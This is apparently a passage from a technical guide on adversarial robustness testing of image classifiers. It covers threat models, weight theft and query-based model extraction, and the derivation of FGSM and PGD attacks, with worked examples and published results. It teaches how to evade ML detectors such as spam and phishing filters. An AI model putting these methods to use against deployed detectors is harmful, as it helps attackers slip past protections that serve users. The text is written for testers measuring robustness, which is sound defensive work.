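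Another obstacle, which Huang, Zheng and colleagues point out, is that the user normally controls the model's input. An attacker may know everything about a skin-cancer app but be unable to alter the photographs that patients take of their own skin. This is a good objection for such apps, but a weak one for a spam filter, where the attacker writes the message, or for a face check that the attacker takes in person.

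Developers could run the model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that other software can't read, but few do. One reason may be speed, since 54% of the apps with models in Sun and colleagues' study used the phone's graphics processor, which is hard to reach from inside such an environment.

### Theft and leaks

An insider or intruder who copies the weight file has the exact weights. In the best-known leak, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA language model online in 2023, about a week after Meta had offered them only to approved researchers.

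It is hard to say how common such leaks are, because a victim may not notice a theft and has little reason to announce one. Agyemang and colleagues exclude malicious Apple insiders from their threat model. That is reasonable for a study of what outsiders can extract, but their figures therefore don't cover insider leaks. A tester can at least ask how many people, contractors and machines have access to the file.

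### Reconstruction through queries

The most ambitious form of model extraction, the use of queries to learn about a model, seeks an equivalent network. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) defines this as finding weights $\hat\theta$ such that

$$f_{\hat\theta}(X) = f_\theta(X) \quad \text{for all inputs } X$$

The recovered weights can differ from the originals, as long as they compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, reorders the weights without changing the function. A gradient attack works equally well with either set of weights, because two functions that agree everywhere have the same input gradient.

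The exact methods rely on how ReLU networks work. Each hidden unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so the network's output is made of linear pieces that meet at creases, where a hidden unit switches on or off. An attacker who finds enough creases can work out the weights of the units that cause them. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that these attacks run in polynomial time but typically need models computed with 64-bit numbers and work only on fairly small or simple architectures. They don't apply to the larger convolutional networks (the standard type for images) that the paper studies, which use 16-bit numbers. Those numbers carry only about three significant digits, and rounding hides the small differences that reveal a crease.

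Researchers are working on these limits. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) studies convolutional networks whose architecture the attacker doesn't know, and *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) studies systems that return only a label. Other researchers add physical measurements, such as a device's electromagnetic emissions, but the attacker must be near the hardware to take them.

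A rough calculation gives a lower limit on the number of queries an attacker needs to determine every weight. Suppose a network has 10 million weights of 16 bits each, or 160 million bits, and sorts images into ten classes. If the system returns only the label, each answer carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, so the attacker needs at least 48 million answers. At one query per second, that would take about a year and a half. If the system returns ten scores of 32 bits each, the minimum falls to 500,000. Trained weights follow patterns, which could reduce these numbers somewhat, but known methods are unlikely to come close to the minimum.

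An approximation of the model is much easier to get than the model itself. An attacker can collect the system's answers and train a substitute model to imitate them, and Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe researchers who fooled Android apps this way. If the substitute is equivalent to the victim network, the attacker is in a white-box setting, as Salem and colleagues say of successful model-stealing attacks. But a substitute that agrees with the victim on 95% of ordinary images may have quite different gradients.

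For large modern networks, then, queries alone usually provide an approximation at best.

### The charge that the white-box attacker is unrealistic

Even attackers who could get the weights may not bother. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial attacks. Grosse (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security*, lists three reasons practitioners gave for calling evasion irrelevant: they control access to the data, the attack doesn't matter for their use, or they doubt the attacker exists.

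Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms from AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Of the rest, those the researchers examined used tricks known for decades.

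This evidence could miss some gradient attacks. Incident databases leave out attacks that nobody notices. The phishing sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would miss any page that an attacker had optimised until the detector confidently called it harmless. At the end of their conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues ask again whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

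They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-place team needed 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. This shows that people with that expertise can evade a detector with a few hundred queries and no access to its internals. But because the contest hid those internals, no team could have computed the detector's gradient, and the results don't show what the teams would have done with the weights.

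Their best argument is that an attacker with the weights of one network would still have to get past the rest of the system. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers, which mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The verdict draws on several layers and is delayed, so an attacker can't easily tell what worked.

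Agyemang and colleagues' work on Apple's models supports the claim that simple tactics are often enough. They inserted invisible zero-width spaces into 20 text messages and changed how one of Apple's SMS filters classified 13 of them. They had this model's file but didn't need gradients. They also wrote phishing messages to test Apple's filters. The filters labelled 8 or 9 out of 10 unaltered messages as "transactional", the category for things like receipts, so a spammer has little reason to use gradients against them.

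Attackers can get many deployed models by downloading them or extracting them from an app. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting intrusions into computer networks, asserts that a real attacker does not have white-box access to a deployed model's gradients. This is false as a general claim, but plausible for a detector that runs on a company's own servers, where outsiders can't inspect or query it.

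*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) measures how much an attacker gains from having the model's gradients. Its main attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose promising changes to a file and then tries them out. To represent an attacker without gradients, the researchers keep the same search but pick the candidate changes at random. Because the comparison is made on a particular system, it is more useful to that system's owner than a general opinion about what attackers do.

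### Kerckhoffs' principle and the permanence of leaks

Supporters of white-box testing reply that security should not depend on attackers being ignorant or lazy. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle even to black-box threat models and consider it unreasonable to assume that the defence algorithm will stay secret.

Applied to a classifier, the principle clearly means that the tester should assume the attacker knows the architecture, the training method and the defence. But it allows the defender a secret key, and it leaves open whether the weights count as one.

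The better argument is that weights work poorly as a secret key, because replacing them requires retraining the model. Many of the old adversarial examples may still work on the new model, since inputs that fool one network often fool similar ones.

Owners may leave the same weights in use for years. Agyemang and colleagues took six SMS-filter files from an iPhone X running iOS 16.7, and four were byte-for-byte identical to files in iOS 26.1. Anyone who had copied those four models from the old phone would also have had exact copies of models in the newer system.

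Nobody can undo a leak, because the owner can't make other people delete their copies. But the damage can shrink if the owner keeps updating the model. If a company retrains every month, for example, a stolen copy soon only approximates the current model. The permanence of a leak therefore matters most for models that owners rarely update, or can't update because they are built into a device.

### The strongest attacker and the most likely one

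Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common, whereas Carlini and colleagues dismiss tests against attackers who are unaware of the defence. The two groups disagree partly because they want to know different things. A company deciding where to spend its security budget needs to know how many attacks will succeed overall:

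$$\text{overall success rate} = \sum_a P(a)\, S(a)$$

Here $P(a)$ is the share of attempts that come from attackers of type $a$, and $S(a)$ is how often those attempts succeed. A white-box test estimates the largest $S(a)$ for a given set of allowed changes but gives no information about $P(a)$.

Suppose 99% of attempts against a company's model use simple tricks that work 20% of the time, and 1% come from someone who has the weights and succeeds 90% of the time. The overall success rate is 19.8% + 0.9% = 20.7%. Halving the success rate of the simple tricks lowers the overall rate to 10.8%, while halving the white-box attacker's success rate lowers it only to about 20.3%. For this company, Apruzzese and colleagues are right that money is better spent on stopping the simple tricks.

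The calculation assumes that the shares stay fixed, but they may change. A person who has the weights can compute adversarial inputs and sell them to people who know nothing about gradients. If those inputs work for everyone, the overall rate could approach 90% even if no more people hold the model, and a company that considers only today's attackers would not anticipate the increase.

The white-box attacker is the strongest only among attackers limited to the same changes to the input. A model that scores well under a small perturbation budget can still be fooled by invisible characters or redesigned phishing pages, so a company has to test for those separately.

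### Which access to assume

A tester should first ask whether an outsider can already get the exact weights. If so, the white-box attacker is a present threat and the test should include one. If not, the choice of test depends on what the result is for. A claim about the worst case still requires a white-box test, while a forecast of attacks in the near future requires a realistic black-box one. Either way, the threat model should assume that the attacker has access to any public base model and knows the design of the defence.

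| System | Access to assume for the worst case | More likely attackers to test as well |
|---|---|---|
| Public model, used unchanged | White-box, with the exact weights | People who use simple tricks and never run the model themselves |
| Private fine-tune of a public model | White-box | Grey-box attackers who have only the base model |
| Model in an app or device | White-box, even if the file is encrypted | People who use simple tricks or attack a similar public model |
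| Private model behind an interface | White-box, to represent a theft or leak | Black-box attackers with a stated query limit, who may train a substitute |

For a model in an app, the tester can reasonably assume that an attacker has less access if trusted hardware protects the whole model while it runs, but not if the hardware protects only a few layers. For a private model behind an interface, the owner should publish the white-box and black-box scores separately and say which attacker each one represents. A bank, for example, would need both scores to decide whether to accept a model. It might accept one that scores 70% in the black-box test and 10% in the white-box test if the bank guards the weights carefully and can replace the model quickly.

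## Building a one-step attack: the fast gradient sign method

An attacker with the exact weights can compute the input gradient in one forward and one backward pass. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, uses that gradient to choose the whole perturbation. No attack with the same limit on perturbation size can do better against the simplest models, but FGSM is often far from the best attack on deep networks because its derivation relies on an approximation that holds only for small changes to the input.

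### Deriving the step

Let $L(x)$ be the loss on input $x$, for fixed weights and a fixed true label, and let $g = \nabla_x L(x)$ be the input gradient. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the first-order expansion of the loss is

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The original loss $L(x)$ doesn't depend on $\delta$, so the attacker only has to maximize the sum while keeping every $|\delta_i|$ at or below ε.

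The ℓ∞ norm limits each value separately, so the attacker can deal with the terms one at a time. If $g_i$ is positive, $g_i\delta_i$ is largest at $\delta_i = \epsilon$. If $g_i$ is negative, it is largest at $\delta_i = -\epsilon$. Either way the term equals $\epsilon|g_i|$, and no allowed change gives more. If $g_i$ is zero, the choice makes no difference, and the sign function returns 0, which leaves the value alone. The result is FGSM:

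$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x)\big)$$

The attack ignores how large each $g_i$ is because an ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel separately. The attacker therefore has no reason to change a pixel by less than ε, even where the slope is slight. The predicted rise in the loss is $\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$, or ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.

### Other norms, chosen targets and valid pixels

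Under an ℓ2 budget, the changes do compete with each other, and the attacker should spend most where the slope is steepest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$ is at most $\|g\|_2\|\delta\|_2$, and it reaches that value only when $\delta$ points along the gradient. The one-step ℓ2 attack is therefore

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x L(x)}{\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2}$$

The FGSM equation is easy to get wrong. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018), which documents a widely used set of attack programs, gives a version with neither the sign nor the division by the norm. Code that followed this equation literally would produce a perturbation whose size depended on the gradient's size, which can be almost zero when the classifier is confident.

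For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the true label with the target $t$ and steps downhill, so that the loss for the target falls:

$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, t)\big)$$

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, suggest a reason to target a specific class even when any error would count. ImageNet has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only make the classifier confuse one breed of sled dog with another. They instead targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, which tends to produce stranger mistakes, such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane.

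The altered image must still be valid, so the attacker finishes by clipping it. On the 0-to-1 scale, the rule that Kurakin and colleagues use becomes

$$x'_i \leftarrow \min\big\{1,\; x_i+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i-\epsilon,\; x'_i\}\big\}$$

After a single FGSM step, every value is already within ε of the original, so clipping only enforces the limits 0 and 1. The derivation still holds with clipping, because each value has its own allowed interval and a linear function is highest at one end of it. In the ℓ2 attack, however, clipping can leave part of the budget unused.

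A budget of 8/255 also moves each colour value by a whole number of levels, so the attacker can save the result as an ordinary image file without rounding. The ℓ2 step usually produces fractions of a level. Papernot and colleagues warn that some perturbations are too small for an 8-bit image to record, so a tester should save the image and reload it before checking the label.

### A worked example

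Logistic regression is a classifier with two labels, +1 and −1, and a single score $s = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. The probability of +1 is $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and the model predicts +1 when the score is positive. Take a model with four inputs, weights $w = (2, -1, 3, -2)$ and $b = 0.2$, and an input $x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6)$ whose true label is +1. The score is

$$1.0 - 0.4 + 0.9 - 1.2 + 0.2 = 0.5$$

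This gives a probability of 0.62, so the model is right. The loss is $-\ln p$, and its derivative with respect to $x_i$ is $-(1-p)\,w_i$, or about $-0.38\,w_i$. With ε = 0.1, the attack makes these changes:

| Input | Weight | Original value | Loss gradient | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.76 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.38 | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | −1.13 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
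| 4 | −2 | 0.6 | 0.76 | +0.1 | 0.7 |

Every change lowers the score. Together they lower it by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.8, to −0.3. The probability of +1 falls to 0.43, and the model now predicts −1.

The first-order expansion predicts that the loss will rise from 0.47 to 0.78, but it actually rises to 0.85, because the loss curves upwards as the score falls. The error does no harm here. The score itself is exactly linear in the inputs, and a lower score always means a higher loss, so the attack has found the worst allowed input. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression for this reason. The smallest budget that brings an input to the decision boundary is also exact:

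$$\epsilon_{\min} = \frac{|s|}{\sum_i |w_i|} = \frac{0.5}{8} = 0.0625$$

To find the robust accuracy of such a model, a tester can count the correctly classified inputs whose $\epsilon_{\min}$ exceeds ε (ignoring the limits on pixel values). No other search can do better, so the white-box attacker is the strongest one in practice as well as in principle. With more than two classes, one step is not always enough even for a linear model, because no single perturbation lines up with every class's weights. The tester then has to run one attack for each wrong label.

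The choice of norm changes the attack. The perturbation in the table has an ℓ2 length of 0.2. An ℓ2 attack of that length on the same example lowers the score by 0.85 instead of 0.8, but it changes the third input by 0.14, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget.

### How small changes add up

With only four inputs, an attacker who picks the direction of each change at random has a reasonable chance of flipping the label. In the example, 2 of the 16 possible combinations flip it.

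Now suppose that a logistic model takes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and that every weight has size 0.02. With ε = 8/255, FGSM shifts the score by

$$\tfrac{8}{255} \times 0.02 \times 3{,}072 \approx 1.93$$

which is enough to lower a probability of 87% to 50%. With random signs, the typical shift is only

$$\tfrac{8}{255} \times 0.02 \times \sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 0.035$$

This lowers the 87% by less than half a percentage point. Knowing the gradient makes the attack about 55 times as effective here, and the factor grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

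These figures hold the size of the weights fixed, but networks with more inputs usually have smaller weights. A common initialisation gives each first-layer weight a size of around $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ inputs, or about 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image. The shift from FGSM then grows as $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, not $\epsilon n$. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures before training, the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient also grows as the square root of the input dimension. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so by this rule the same ε shifts the score about 7 times as far.

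### The results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on several models, and the results made the attack famous. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, they used ε = 0.25:

| Model | Data and budget | Error under attack | Average confidence in wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier with no hidden layers | MNIST, ε = 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST, ε = 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
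| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Each unit in a maxout network computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest. In another test, a logistic regression model distinguished 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under attack at ε = 0.25.

These budgets are not comparable with the ones used today. A budget of 0.25 on MNIST is about 64 levels out of 255, and the changes are plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it because the digits are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read them. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed data with a standard deviation of about 0.5, not to pixels on the 0-to-1 scale. For the same reason, a tester who applies a step of 8/255 after the software has rescaled the image runs an attack of a different size from the one in the threat model.

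In the best-known example, a perturbation with a budget ε of only 0.007 made GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, label a panda as a gibbon. This ε corresponds to a single level of an 8-bit image after the network's rescaling.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Designers choose components such as ReLU units because nearly linear networks are easier to train. In such a network, small changes to thousands of input values add up, much as they do in logistic regression. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial examples lie in small, improbable pockets of the input space, which highly nonlinear networks somehow create.

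"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" offers FGSM's success as its main evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, since the attack treats the network as linear. The paper also follows one image along the attack direction. The logits changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. A radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points, behaves much less linearly. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%. The comparison is weak, though, because this network is also a poor classifier.

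Theorists have since proved a version of the claim. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) studies networks with random weights and $d$ inputs, scaled so that the input has length $\sqrt{d}$ and the output is around 1. It shows that the gradient's length is also around 1, and that the gradient hardly changes unless the perturbation's length approaches $\sqrt{d}$. One step of roughly constant length along the gradient is therefore enough to change the sign of the output, and the length of that step relative to the input shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result for a wider range of networks. Both results concern random weights and may not hold for trained networks. Bubeck and colleagues note that some trained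 networks resist one-step attacks but not multi-step ones, and that theorists have yet to explain this.

### Evidence against it

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the argument leaves out the original score. If an image gains more pixels of the same kind, the attack shifts the score further, but the score itself also grows, so the numerator and denominator in the formula for $\epsilon_{\min}$ grow together. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, trained a linear classifier at each size, and measured the perturbation needed to get 99% of the digits misclassified. It was about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, even though the larger images had 51 times as many pixels.

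Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the noise, so an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary, and a person would then be unsure of the class as well. Linearity is therefore not sufficient to produce adversarial examples. They propose instead that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary tilts in directions in which the training images hardly vary, so that it runs close to the data.

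The experiment with enlarged digits is less convincing about dimension in general, because stretching a small image adds almost no new detail. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank high-resolution images to four sizes and trained 192 networks, each at one size. Using a multi-step attack, they found that networks were consistently easier to fool at higher resolutions. For one classifier of vegetable seeds, the typical change per pixel needed for a 90% success rate fell from about 1.4 levels at 64 × 64 to 0.7 levels at 400 × 400. Dimension seems to matter for real images, but the study doesn't establish whether the cause is geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

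*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) provides the most direct test of linearity. It presents a way to find every point where a straight line through the input space crosses from one linear piece of a ReLU network to the next. If the network were linear around an image, the line from the image to its FGSM version would stay within one piece, but Sotoudeh and Thakur found that it crossed many. For normally trained networks in one test, the attack direction had a median of 1.36 times as many crossings per unit of distance as a random direction (interquartile range 0.99 to 1.76).

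Crossings matter more when the slope changes a lot from piece to piece, and Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the gradients along the way differed from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average. They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had fewer crossings, which fits poorly with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around 100 CIFAR-10 images for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary was near. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one direction to the next, so adversarial examples do fill broad regions, as Goodfellow and colleagues thought in 2014. But the boundary curved more in these directions than in random ones, and training on attacked images made the boundary flatter, which undermines the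 2014 paper's linear explanation of adversarial examples.

Researchers have proposed several other explanations. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that adversarial examples arise because networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that an attacker can exploit this overlap by activating combinations of features that natural images never produce. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found that the set of images a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class extends in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, whereas real photographs of a class vary in only about 20. A set that large passes close to almost any image. They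 also note that there is still no consensus on the cause, and that the linear explanation does not easily account for the advantage of many steps over one.

The linear explanation still helps explain why one gradient gives so much information about thousands of input values at once, but it is no longer tenable as a full explanation of why adversarial examples exist. FGSM doesn't depend on it, because the loss only has to be higher at the end of the step and doesn't have to rise at a constant rate along the way.

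### What one step can establish

A classifier's accuracy under FGSM is an upper limit on its robust accuracy, because any attack that succeeds within the budget, however crude, shows that the classifier isn't robust on that image. A classifier that gets 30% of images right under FGSM can't have a robust accuracy above 30%, but its robust accuracy could be zero.

The limit can be very loose. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a Google image classifier, on 50,000 ImageNet images. The smallest budgets roughly halved its accuracy, but raising ε as far as 32 levels out of 255 hardly reduced it further. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack is never weaker with a larger one. FGSM gains little because it always takes the longest step allowed, and the gradient at the starting point is a poor approximation of how the loss changes that far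 away.

A tester can improve the attack by also trying shorter steps in the same direction and keeping any that works. Each one takes only one forward pass to test. But this still searches only one line through the set of allowed images.

Accuracy under a one-step attack is least trustworthy for models trained on such attacks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a version of Inception v3 on images altered with a single step towards the least likely class. Against the same attack with a budget of 8 levels, the model classified 74.5% of images correctly, about three points below its accuracy on unaltered images. When they repeated small steps towards that class within the same budget, accuracy fell to 3.0%, close to the 1.8% for a network with no such training.

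Kurakin and colleagues also found a problem they call label leaking. A network trained on FGSM images classified 88.7% of FGSM images correctly, but only 76.6% of unaltered images. The attacker uses the true label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation carries information about that label, and the network had apparently learned to use that information. They therefore advise against testing with one-step attacks that use the true label, and recommend using the model's predicted label or a target such as the least likely class instead.

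FGSM remains in use because it takes little compute. This matters in training, where the attack has to run at every update, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) finds that carefully designed one-step methods can compete with many-step ones there. In testing, *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses FGSM as its main gradient attack, while calling it "one attack surface, not the complete picture". Relying on FGSM is reasonable for quick screening, but not for a claim that a model is robust. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes the usual standard for such claims as accuracy under many-step PGD or under AutoAttack, a fixed set of complementary attacks. Salvatore and colleagues report that a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images scores 0% under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

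FGSM is also a good first test of the tester's own software. An undefended classifier should lose much of its accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. If it doesn't, the most likely cause is a mistake such as a reversed sign, a budget on the wrong scale or a gradient taken with respect to the wrong variable. The tester should find the mistake before building a more complex attack.

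## Strengthening the attack with many steps

FGSM can miss an adversarial example because it spends the whole budget in one step. Suppose an input has a single value, which the attacker can change by an amount δ with |δ| ≤ 0.1. Suppose also that the classifier's margin, meaning the score of the true class minus the highest other score, is

$$g(\delta) = 100(\delta - 0.03)^2 - 0.05$$

A negative margin means the classifier gives the wrong label. The unaltered input has a margin of 0.04, so the classifier labels it correctly. The margin's slope there is −6, so the attacker increases δ. At δ = 0.1, the linear approximation predicts a margin of −0.56, but the actual margin is 0.44 and the attack fails. At δ = 0.02, the margin is −0.04 and the attack succeeds, as it would for any δ between about 0.008 and 0.052.

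When an input has thousands of values, the best direction for changing them shifts along the way, so the attacker has to recompute the gradient after each short step rather than just try several step lengths. Kurakin and colleagues called this the basic iterative method. They changed every pixel value by one level out of 255 at a time, and after each step they clipped the image so that no value differed from the original by more than the budget. For a budget of 8 levels they took 10 steps, enough to reach the edge of the allowed range. Against Inception v3, the method worked better than FGSM at every budget below 48 levels.

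### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the same procedure from a random point and made it the usual test of robustness under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The attacker climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.) Each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

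where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns a point that has left the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. The whole attack runs as follows:

1. Add a random change of at most ε to every value of the input, and clip the result to valid pixel values.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass to get the label, the loss and the input gradient at the current point.
3. If the model mislabels the point, store it as a success. Otherwise, store it if its loss is the highest so far.
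4. Move every value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
5. Project the result back into the allowed set.
6. Repeat from the second instruction until the steps run out, and check the final point too.
7. If the attack has not succeeded, start again from another random point.

For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection is the clipping rule from FGSM. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε, then clips the pixels. The ℓ2 version also steps along the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, instead of along its sign.

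Storing the worst point matters because the last point may not be the worst. In the one-dimensional example, steps of 0.05 from zero take the attacker to 0.05, where the margin is −0.01, then back to zero, then to 0.05 again. After an even number of steps the attacker is back at the unaltered input, so a program that checked only the final point would report that the attack had failed.

Mądry and colleagues compared FGSM with PGD on the same CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255. They used an ordinary residual network and a version ten times as wide, and trained each on unaltered images, on FGSM images or on PGD images:

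| Training images | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Unaltered | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | Simple | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | Simple | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

A tester who relied on FGSM would choose the wide network trained on FGSM images, which classifies 95.1% of FGSM images correctly but none of the PGD images. FGSM therefore gives scores that are too high and can also rank the networks in the wrong order. Accuracy under the two attacks differs least on the networks trained with PGD, by 8 to 10 percentage points.

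### Step size, number of steps and restarts

If the step size is too large, more steps don't help. In the example, steps of 0.08 from zero bounce between 0 and 0.08 forever, and the classifier is correct at both points. A very small step size wastes passes. With a step size of 0.0005, the attacker needs 16 steps to first succeed.

For 100 steps, Mądry and colleagues set the step size to 2.5ε/100. A pixel value that starts at one edge of its allowed range may have to move 2ε to reach the other edge, and 100 such steps cover 2.5ε, which leaves some room to move along the boundary. By contrast, with ε = 8 levels, an attack of 7 steps of 2 levels can move a value by only 14 levels, when it may need to move by 16. Mądry and colleagues used those settings in training. When they tested the wide network with the same settings, its accuracy was 50.0%, and 20 steps of the same size reduced it to 45.8%.

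A fixed step size is still a compromise, because long steps are better for exploring and short ones for finishing. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls. The tester only has to choose the total number of steps. With 100 steps, APGD checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size didn't change at the last check and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. Each step also includes a quarter of the previous movement, which steadies the search while the steps are long.

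Croce and Hein ran APGD against six versions of PGD on 43 networks, using three fixed step sizes, each with and without that carry-over. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat all six on 32 of the networks. Most of the exceptions were networks whose defences made the gradient unreliable, where the largest possible steps happened to work best.

The number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Croce and Hein found that the loss under fixed-step PGD levels off after a few steps unless the step size is extremely small, and that such small steps give no better final result. A report of "1,000-step PGD" may therefore describe an attack that stopped improving early. Doubling the number of steps and reporting how much the score falls is more informative.

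Restarts help when the outcome depends on where the attack begins. If a single run succeeds on some image 10% of the time, five independent runs will succeed at least once 41% of the time, and twenty runs 88% of the time. Mądry and colleagues measured the effect of steps and restarts on their PGD-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3:

| Attack | Forward and backward passes per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
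| FGSM | 2 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 80 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 200 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 1,600 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 4,000 | 89.3% |

The last attack takes 50 times as much computation as the 40-step one and lowers accuracy by 3.9 points.

Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that no other attack based only on gradients of the loss would find points with much higher loss.

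This is good evidence that restarting PGD on the same loss soon stops helping, but weaker evidence about other attacks, for two reasons. A small difference in loss can still change the score, because an image near the decision boundary needs only a slightly higher loss to change its predicted label. That may be why 20 starts lowered the MNIST accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points. The experiment also used only the cross-entropy loss, and on some networks that loss is the main reason PGD fails.

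### Choosing the loss

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

The cat photograph from the first section has logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and −2.0 for "ship", and the weights in this sum are about −0.28, 0.27 and 0.01. If the designers multiply every logit by 200, each image keeps the same label. But the probability of "dog" falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, and ordinary 32-bit numbers can't represent positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds all three weights to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD stays at its starting point, and the network appears robust.

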